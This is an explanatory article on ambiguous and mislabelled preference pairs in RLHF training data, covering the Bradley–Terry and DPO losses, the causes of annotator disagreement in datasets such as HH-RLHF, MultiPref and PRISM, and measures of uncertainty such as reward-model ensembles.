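# Ambiguous preference pairs in AI training data: how common they are, whether they harm learning, and whether to remove them

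## What is a preference pair, and how does a model learn from it?

To build a chat assistant, developers pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then, in most cases, tune it on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A judge compares the two responses, and training moves the model towards the sort of response that judges pick. Some pairs are ambiguous because judges disagree about them or can hardly tell the two responses apart, but one response is still labelled as chosen. Researchers disagree about how much damage ambiguous pairs do and whether developers should delete them.

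Comparisons are useful for training because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people and AI models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using such comparisons to improve a model.

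### How a pair is made

HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that much later research reuses, is an example of how preference pairs are collected. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers were hired to chat with a language model about any text-based task. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. For a separate part of the data, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Each pair consists of the conversation so far, the two replies and the worker's choice. Datasets differ in size and subject, but according to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), every pair includes at least a prompt, two responses and a record of which response the annotator preferred.

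*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes two example pairs from HH-RLHF. In one, the user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected reply asks what kind of program the user is looking for. In the other, the user wants the home address of the singer Demi Lovato. The chosen reply refuses, and the rejected reply offers an address. Most people would find the second choice easy and the first close to arbitrary, but the dataset records both pairs in the same form. Lambert also stresses that "chosen" means only "better than the other one", so both responses in a pair may be wrong.

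Human judges are expensive, so many developers now use a language model instead. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt from the developers' own fine-tuned model, scoring them with a second model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the lowest. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar method with no human labels. Some pairs are not judged at all. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of the preference pairs for the open model OLMo 3 match an answer from one fairly large model with an answer from a much smaller one, presumably because the larger model is expected to write better. The leading companies have not made public how they mix human and AI judgements.

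### From two scores to a loss

In the classic version of RLHF, the pairs train a reward model. This is a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually make it out of the fine-tuned language model itself, by adding a final layer that outputs one value. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

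P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

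This assumption can predict people's choices well, though it looks crude. In reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness data alone, the gap between two replies' scores very closely predicted how often crowdworkers picked the higher-scoring one. Models trained on helpful and harmless data together were slightly under-confident.

Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the recorded choice. Take the margin, here the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

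loss = −log σ(margin).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. It is close to zero when that probability is nearly 100%, and it grows as the model gives more probability to the other response.

Suppose the reward model starts out with the pair the wrong way round, scoring the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 2. The margin is −1, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 27%. A training step changes the scores in whatever direction lowers the loss, and a little calculus shows that this means raising the chosen score and lowering the rejected score by equal amounts, each in proportion to 1 − σ(margin). This quantity is the probability that the model still gives to the recorded loser. With a step size of 1, and with the two scores free to move on their own, two steps on the same pair go like this:

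| | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Margin | Probability of recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 27% | 1.31 |
| After one step | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.46 | 61% | 0.49 |
| After two steps | 2.12 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 77% | 0.26 |

The first step moves each score by 0.73 and the second by 0.39. The steps keep shrinking as the margin grows, but they never reach zero, because a wider margin always lowers the loss slightly.

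A real reward model computes both scores with the same network, so a training step on this pair also shifts the scores of thousands of other responses. The model could not generalize from its pairs without these shifts, but they also allow a bad label on one pair to affect others.

Once the reward model is ready, the developers use it to train the policy, which is the language model they want to improve. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

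Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy already contains an implied score for every response, equal to β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y to the prompt, π_ref(y) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting point, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy can move from the reference. The margin is now the difference between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and the loss is still −log σ(margin). Each training step makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the change is again larger when the implied scores put the pair in the wrong order. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every implied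 score starts at zero, so every pair, including the address request and the running routine, starts with a margin of zero and a predicted probability of 50%.

### Hard labels and soft labels

Everything so far assumes a hard label, which records a winner and nothing else. A soft label records a probability instead, for instance the share of annotators who preferred A. If that share is p and m is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss becomes

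loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

With p = 1, the second term disappears and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With p = 0.75, training widens the gap m only until it reaches about 1.1, where the model predicts that A wins 75% of the time. A larger gap raises the loss. With p = 0.5, the best gap is zero. With a hard label, widening the gap always lowers the loss, even if the annotators were evenly split on the pair.

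Early work on learning from comparisons with deep networks allowed for ties. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A person could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or say that the two could not be compared. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out the incomparable pairs. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers marked how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and treated all the others as wins of equal weight, with no ties. Lambert describes the same reduction to a binary signal in other projects. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that this reduction keeps only the direction of a preference and not its strength.

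### What the record leaves out

Suppose four people compare responses A and B, and the vote is 4–0 for A, 3–1 for A, or 2–2. As soft labels, these votes become 1, 0.75 and 0.5, the share who chose A. Majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls standard practice, gives the 4–0 and 3–1 pairs the same hard label, with A as the winner. The 2–2 pair has no majority, so the dataset's builders must call it a tie, drop it, or pick a winner by some convention, which could give it that label too.

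The rule for handling split votes can greatly change how often two groups of annotators appear to disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measures how often experts and crowdworkers favor opposite responses in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judge every pair. With the same votes, the two groups' verdicts name opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs if a split between two annotators counts as a tie, and on 29.8% if A wins such splits.

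MultiPref is unusual in having four votes per comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed datasets with at least two independent judgements of each response, and notes that many open datasets don't qualify because their annotators each rate different responses. Most comparisons in one dataset it did use had a single labeller, so only a small part of that dataset was usable. Jha reports that each conversation in PRISM, another well-known dataset, has exactly one rater. Even when several people vote, their individual votes may not be published. For MultiPref and HelpSteer2, only combined labels were public until Zhang and colleagues published the individual ones with help from the datasets' creators.

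When each pair gets only one judgement, that judgement is a random draw from the opinions a larger group would have given. If the group would split 3–1, there is a one-in-four chance that the dataset lists the less popular response as chosen. If it would split 2–2, either response is equally likely to be listed as chosen. In both cases, the entry looks the same as one for a pair on which everyone agrees.

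Collecting more votes on a pair helps, but *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that vote counts cannot always show why the votes are split. Suppose a very large number of anonymous judges, all required to pick a winner, divide exactly in half. Every judge might be unsure and answer differently on another day. Half might firmly prefer A while the other half firmly prefer B. Or every judge might find the responses equal and pick one at random because the form has no option for a tie. All three cases produce the same 50–50 count, so no analysis of that count can tell them apart, however many judges there are.

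Changing how the question is asked can separate these groups. If the same person judges the same pair twice, people with firm preferences will repeat their answer, while those who waver or pick at random will contradict themselves half the time. If there is also a box for "tie" or "can't say", those who pick at random will tick it. Saravanan and colleagues show that, in their model, both changes are needed to determine all three quantities: the average preference, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of non-answers. Their experiments use only synthetic data, but the impossibility result doesn't depend on them, and it holds even in the favourable case it assumes, where people who are forced to choose do so without bias. Typical preference data includes neither repeated judgments nor a box for "tie" or "can't say".

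### Unsure people and unsure models

Labels can be uncertain because people disagree with one another or find the two responses about equal. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls this randomness in the labels aleatoric uncertainty, and uses epistemic uncertainty for a reward model's lack of knowledge, which comes from having seen too little data of the relevant kind. For example, a model trained on few pairs about legal questions may score two legal answers badly even though any lawyer would agree on which is better. More pairs of the same kind reduce epistemic uncertainty. They don't make people agree, but they can help the model estimate more accurately how much people disagree.

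Disagreement among raters and uncertainty in the model need separate measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the first by the spread among several human ratings, and the second by the spread among several networks that estimate the same value. For preference pairs, an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same data, can measure the model's uncertainty. The margin from a single reward model can't distinguish the two, because a margin near zero might mean that the model has learned that the responses are equally good, or that it hasn't learned how to compare them.

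Using more than one model helps to interpret the running routine pair. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and computed the pair's margin with each model. The average was 0.0027 and the standard deviation 0.22, compared with an average of 9.16 for the address request. If half of the models had favoured one reply by 3 points and the other half had favoured the other by 3, the average would still have been about zero, but the standard deviation would have been 3. Instead, all ten models scored the two replies nearly equally. This suggests a near-tie in the data more than a failure of the models to learn the difference, though ten models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake.

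## What makes a pair ambiguous, and how is that different from a wrong label?

The running routine pair is near-tied, meaning that its two responses are about equally good. Both ask nearly the same question, so the crowdworker could pick either one without making a mistake. A split pair is one where annotators disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues give an example from MultiPref, in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response works through a numbered list of things to consider in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some people want the list and some want the short answer. Near-tied and split pairs are both ambiguous, because neither has a clearly right label.

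A mislabelled pair has a correct label, but the dataset records the opposite one. In an HH-RLHF example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." The rejected response recommends breaking the material into smaller parts, reviewing it regularly, avoiding distractions and resting well. The ten reward models gave this pair an average margin of −5.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the recorded choice under the Bradley–Terry model. The models had trained on the same dataset, including its wrong labels, but what they learned from the other pairs outweighed this one.

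A label that goes against the majority isn't necessarily wrong. If a pair's only annotator honestly held the minority view, they made no mistake, so the pair is split rather than mislabelled.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a practical way to tell an unpopular opinion from an error. For each pair of sentences, four annotators decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged everyone's explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who gave it still stood by any of their explanations for it. Preference datasets rarely include a second round like this, so researchers usually have to guess from the two responses whether the annotator made a mistake.

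*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines legitimate disagreement more narrowly. Its method filters out logical inconsistencies as errors and treats a disagreement as legitimate if it doesn't change which of the two responses ranks higher. A disagreement over how much better A is would pass that test. It is less clear how the method would treat a disagreement over which response is better, as in the necklace example.

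### Opposite choices, or a tie against a winner?

Split pairs and near-tied pairs overlap, because annotators who must pick a winner between two equally good responses will split their votes. If the form lets annotators mark ties, researchers can see how much of the disagreement is of this milder kind.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students on each pair. They could choose either response or neither. The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs. On 22%, one picked a winner and the other had no preference, and on the remaining 19% they picked opposite winners. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators compared research ideas produced by AI systems and gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons. They picked opposite winners on just 10%,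 so in most of their disagreements one annotator picked a winner and the other called a tie. The sample was small (the interval around the 44% runs from 30% to 58%), and research ideas are very different from chat replies. Still, people can easily read a low agreement rate as a sign that annotators want opposite things, when many of them disagree only about whether one option is better.

Zhang and colleagues studied what they call diverging preferences. They took pairs on which annotators disagreed and left out those where every annotator had either called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. Their findings are therefore about the more serious disagreements rather than all split pairs.

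### Why annotators split

To explain these disagreements, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2, and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
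| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. The necklace pair is an example of verbosity, the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research found that annotators favor longer responses on average, but many individuals may still dislike them. Format covers disagreements over headings and lists. Aesthetic taste matters mostly for creative requests, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

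An underspecified prompt has more than one sensible reading. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it prints a command prompt and waits for input. The better response depends on what the user wanted, and the annotators couldn't ask.

Annotators disagreed over two ways of refusing in 20% of the MultiPref cases and in none of the HelpSteer2 cases. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains much of the gap, since provocative prompts lead to more refusals for annotators to disagree about.

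The last class covers errors in the responses, not errors by the annotators. One HelpSteer2 response to a request for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. One annotator may notice such an error while another misses it, or both may notice it and disagree about how much it matters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly cites older research on language data, listing ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and plural values as sources of disagreement.

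The coders' own agreement was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. This kappa counted a match only when coders listed exactly the same causes for a pair. Krippendorff's alpha, computed to give partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. This agreement seems respectable given how fuzzy the categories are.

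A bigger problem with the conclusion about annotator error is that the list has no entry for carelessness. Two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or layout, so a coder who looks for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one. The responses in the necklace pair would still be 356 and 53 words long if one annotator had clicked at random. The study gives good evidence that most strong disagreements have a plausible explanation in taste or in the prompt, but it can't establish how often that explanation is correct.

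### Mistakes and forced choices

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three new annotators judge each of 160 pairs from HH-RLHF and explain their reasoning. The researchers sorted the dataset by how many of eight strong reward models agreed with each label, then drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Besides picking a winner, the new annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", which the original crowdworkers could not.

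The researchers then examined three groups of suspect pairs. In one, all eight models and most of the new annotators went against the original label. In another, most of the annotators called both responses bad. The last group contained pairs on which the annotators disagreed with each other. Six sources of unreliability emerged, in very different proportions:

| Source | Everyone contradicts the label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagree |
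|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Mislabelling accounts for most of the cases where all eight models contradict the label. In one such pair, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen response suggests board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. In another, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response advises talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected one suggests a dog bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues consider the right answer to the dog question straightforward, though a crowdworker might have deliberately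 picked the first response because it was funny.

When the new annotators disagreed with each other, mislabelling was almost never the reason. This is partly true by definition, since a pair with an obvious winner won't divide a fresh panel. The other causes resemble those that Zhang and colleagues describe. When a traveller asks for recommendations, one response may suggest shopping and the other the zoo, and the annotator doesn't know which the traveller would enjoy. Annotators may also have different criteria, with one wanting a direct answer and another a follow-up question. Those with different thresholds see the same strengths and flaws but disagree about whether they are big enough to matter. If both responses give poor tips for cooling down, one annotator may reject both while another prefers the better-worded one. This is again a disagreement between a tie and a winner, and it was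 the most common source in this group.

Pairs with two bad responses are a different case, because annotators often agree about them. Both replies might explain how to cheat in an exam, or drift into talk about TV shows. Yeh and colleagues found more agreement among their annotators on harmlessness pairs than on helpfulness pairs, and suggest that this is because so many of them chose "both are bad". The original crowdworkers had to pick a winner, so they either guessed or relied on a trivial detail. One bad response can be worse than the other, but when they are equally bad, the pair is nearly tied and the forced choice makes its label arbitrary, even if annotators agree that both are bad.

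The percentages are rough because they come from 160 pairs and three annotators, but 64% and 2% are far enough apart that a clear difference would remain even with a good deal of error.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Every explanation so far assumes that annotators hold an opinion, even if they differ or misclick. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave answers close to random. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people also build preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of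 a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum by how much they reveal about what the person values. Non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no view, reveal nothing. Constructed preferences reveal something, because they reflect considerations the person does care about, but a different wording or a different day might bring other considerations to mind. Genuine preferences reveal the most and stay fairly stable over time and across wordings. They add a separate category, measurement artifacts, for answers that result from a confusing task or from not reading the response.

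Their evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored identical responses to identical prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on the reader's mood. A third case involved a reply that only repeated the user's message. The same person scored it at 1 and at 47, and the researchers considered the 47 an artifact.

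These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at cases where people had contradicted themselves. They acknowledge that coding these cases required interpretation, and that an extreme non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference. Inattention could also explain the contradictions, but the researchers reply that inconsistencies vary with the content and wording of the prompt and persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

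The other difficulty is that the scores are for single items, while preference pairs call for a choice between two. Someone whose scores vary by 30 points will still reliably choose a response they would score around 90 over one they would score around 10. The variation determines their choice only when the two scores are close. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that many such choices probably rest on stable preferences.

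For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were the unreliable ones, and the researchers decided to test models only on the "much better" choices.

People can also judge the same pair differently when the question is asked in a different way. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study judged every pair twice, at different times, once by choosing between the responses and once by rating each response separately from 1 to 5. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' direct choices matched each other. The pairs that produced large disagreements were also mostly different in the two formats, with an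 overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous under all conditions. Some of this mismatch is expected, because two people can rate a response very differently and still agree that it is better than the alternative. But the results suggest that ambiguity depends partly on who is judging and what they are asked to do, not only on the two texts.

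### Why the cause matters

A dataset might list B as the winner in three different kinds of pair. In the first, 95% of people would prefer A, but the annotator clicked the wrong button. In the second, the responses are equally good. In the third, people's tastes differ, and 60% prefer A. The dataset records all three the same way, but under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score minus B's should be about 2.9 for the first pair, 0 for the second and 0.4 for the third.

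Swapping the winner fixes only the careless click. On the tie, it replaces an arbitrary push towards B with one towards A. On the taste pair, it makes the label match the majority's preference, but a hard label still pushes the score difference well past 0.4. A soft label would suit that pair much better, provided there are enough votes to estimate the 60–40 split.

Extra votes are good for exposing a careless click, because everyone else will pick the other response. They are less useful for distinguishing a tie from an even split between people with firm opinions, because Saravanan and colleagues proved that both can produce the same count. The difference may not matter for some purposes, since the predicted probability should be 50% in either case. It matters a great deal to a developer who wants to serve both groups, for instance by adapting responses to each user, because a true tie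 doesn't involve two groups with different preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a soft label of 75% for A is defensible when someone picks A 75% of the time because different legitimate considerations come to mind. They object when the person has no view, or when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. They recommend excluding or giving less weight to answers from people with no view (non-attitudes), improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and keeping genuine preferences even when people disagree.

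Consistency checks will miss disagreements caused by unclear instructions. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still answer consistently for years. Clearer instructions might remove their disagreement, even though it looks like a stable difference in values. Some of the disagreements that Yeh and colleagues classify as different criteria could have this cause.

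Yeh and colleagues have tried to treat pairs according to cause. Their cleaning method swaps the winner where all eight reward models contradict the label, and keeps most of the pairs on which people differ in taste, criteria or thresholds. It removes harmlessness pairs whose labels get little support from the models, because both responses are often bad. The method infers the cause from the models' votes, because nobody can interview the annotators of a whole dataset, and it will sometimes be wrong. The researchers found that 36% of the suspect pairs they examined in the group marked for swapping had some cause other than mislabelling.

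## How is uncertainty about a pair measured?

Researchers can measure uncertainty about a pair by asking people for more judgements or by computing a measure from reward models. Extra judgements show human disagreement directly, but they cost money for every pair. Model-based measures are practical to run on a whole dataset, and much of the work on cleaning preference data relies on them. Different measures often identify different pairs as ambiguous, so a claim about "ambiguous pairs" can depend heavily on which measure the researchers used.

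### Several annotators per pair

The simplest measure is the vote share, but with few annotators it is a rough estimate. Suppose 75% of a large population would prefer A to B. Four people drawn at random from that population will vote 4–0 for A 32% of the time, vote 3–1 for A 42% of the time, tie 21% of the time, and favor B the remaining 5% of the time. Even when the population is evenly divided, four votes will be unanimous one time in eight.

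A strength scale records how strongly annotators prefer a response, which vote shares do not. MultiPref annotators can mark a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point gap between two responses as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. When two annotators prefer opposite responses, the vote is 1–1 whether their preferences are slight or significant, but on the scale it looks like a serious disagreement only if they are significant.

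To summarize agreement on such a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Here is an invented example with two annotators and a scale from −2 (B significantly better) to +2 (A significantly better).

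| Pair | Annotator X | Annotator Y | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The observed average squared difference is 6/5 = 1.2. The chance value is the average squared difference when each of X's five answers is compared with each of Y's five, whichever pair they belong to. Over these 25 combinations it is 3.6, so κ = 1 − 1.2/3.6 = 0.67. Ordinary Cohen's kappa counts near misses as full disagreements and would be only 0.25, because the annotators gave the same answer on just two pairs.

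Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, meaning that squared disagreement was 73% and 61% of what chance would produce. That is poor agreement, but kappa describes a whole dataset and doesn't show which pairs are responsible. It also depends on how varied the pairs are. If two annotators only ever answer "tie" or "A slightly better", and their answers are unrelated, kappa is zero even though they never differ by more than one step. A dataset full of near-ties can therefore have as low a kappa as one full of strong disagreements.

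Vote shares have a similar problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyze mathematically. In their model, each response has an average value and a spread around it, because people value the same response differently. The share of people who prefer A is

Φ( (average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²) ),

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root is 1.5, about 75% of people prefer A. If the averages differ by 10 and the square root is 15, the answer is still 75%. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number never changes a vote share, so comparisons alone can't reveal the scale of either.

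To fix this, they propose asking two coarse questions about each response on its own, whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are set at 0 and 1, and 84% of people place a response above the low bar and 50% place it above the high bar, its average and spread must both be 1. Preference datasets rarely include such answers, so the researchers generated them with outside reward models and AI judges. This makes the method affordable, but the scale then comes from model outputs instead of people's answers.

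### The same annotator asked twice

Asking someone the same question twice measures how consistent their choice is. If they pick A with probability q each time, their two answers will differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5 and 18% when q is 0.9.

In Memory-Aware Reward Modeling, ten people judged pairs again after three days and changed their choice in 32% of comparisons. We would expect this rate if everyone picked their favorite 80% of the time on every pair, but also if people chose at random on 64% of pairs and never changed their choice on the rest. Telling these two situations apart from such answers alone would take at least four judgements of each pair by the same person.

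Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or asking about a different item that involves the same value. An answer that changes over time suggests that the person has no real view. One that changes with the wording suggests that they formed the preference on the spot, and one that changes with the order of the options suggests that they are putting in as little effort as possible.

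To test the effect of rewording, they used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In 281 comparisons of prompts with equivalent meanings, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The 15-point limit is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's own scores. Like the PRISM scores, these are ratings of single items, not choices between two items.

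The main obstacle is that few preference datasets contain repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because, within each dataset, the same people had rated identical or similar content more than once. They suggest that developers repeat a small subset of items, which would cost far less than repeating them all.

Repeating the comparison with the same annotator also does not reveal disagreement between people with consistent preferences, such as when some always prefer the long answer about necklaces and others always prefer the short one.

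### The gap between two ratings

When ratings decide which response is chosen, as in many datasets with AI judges, the gap between the two ratings is already available. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to define the difficulty of a pair, with smaller gaps meaning harder pairs. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI ratings, the paper counts a pair as difficult if the gap is below 0.5. It also mentions other measures, such as the margin from a reward model or the DPO loss, but these require extra computation.

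A small gap between one rater's scores means that the rater found the two responses about equally good, but other raters might have strong and opposite opinions. Averaging several people's ratings doesn't reveal this disagreement. If one person gives A a 5 and B a 1, and another gives A a 1 and B a 5, the average gap is zero, the same as when both people give both responses a 3.

Rating errors also matter when the cutoff is small. If each rating is typically off by half a point and the errors are independent, the gap between the two ratings is typically off by about 0.7. That is more than the cutoff of 0.5, so many pairs near the cutoff would fall on the other side of it if the judge rated them again. The error in the gap could be smaller, because a judge's errors cancel out when the judge is too generous to both responses.

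### Ten reward models trained on the same data

When the dataset has neither extra votes nor ratings, reward models can fill the gap. For each HH-RLHF pair, Wang and colleagues computed the margin with each of their ten reward models and then the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the margins, then

mean = (d₁ + … + d₁₀) / 10

standard deviation = √( [(d₁ − mean)² + … + (d₁₀ − mean)²] / 10 ).

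The mean is called "preference strength". A high mean indicates a clear preference that matches the label, a mean near zero indicates an ambiguous pair, and a strongly negative mean indicates a probable labelling error.

To check this interpretation, they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 label the validation set, which is data held back from training. They sorted the pairs by mean margin, divided them into groups of 500 and compared GPT-4's labels with the original ones. The labels matched on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest means, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest.

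This is good evidence that the mean orders pairs sensibly. With 500 pairs, 54.4% is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. In the lowest group, GPT-4 contradicted the recorded label about five times out of six, much too often for those pairs to be merely ambiguous. But GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and if so, the agreement overstates how well the mean tracks human opinion.

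The standard deviation follows a different pattern from the mean. Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs into 20 groups by mean margin and found that the standard deviation forms a U shape. It is low and stable in the middle, where means are near zero, and rises towards both ends. The three example pairs fit this pattern:

| Pair | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Probability of recorded choice, one standard deviation either side of the mean |
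|---|---|---|---|
| Studying for a test (wrong label) | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Running routine (near-tied) | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 45% to 56% |
| Home address (clear) | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.97% to 99.996% |

So "near-tied" and "high-uncertainty" mean different things. *RewardUQ* criticizes ordinary reward models for returning a single score with no indication of how far off it may be. An ensemble's spread gives that indication, but a developer who removed the pairs with the largest spread would delete the address request, which has an obvious answer, before the running routine.

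Wang and colleagues suggest that the models disagree on very strong preferences and on serious errors partly because the clearest pairs may contain simple patterns that models learn in fragile ways. Differences in the scale of the models' scores may also contribute. If one model's scores are all 10% larger than another's, their margins will differ by 0.9 on a pair with a margin of 9 and by almost nothing on a tie. The standard deviations for the address and studying pairs are 11% and 13% of the size of their means, which is about what differences in scale would produce.

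The last column of the table, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula, shows that the choice of units also matters. The running routine has by far the widest range of predicted probabilities of the three pairs, because the logistic function is steep near zero and almost flat at the ends. It is therefore the most uncertain pair by that measure, even though it is the least uncertain by the spread of the same ten models' margins.

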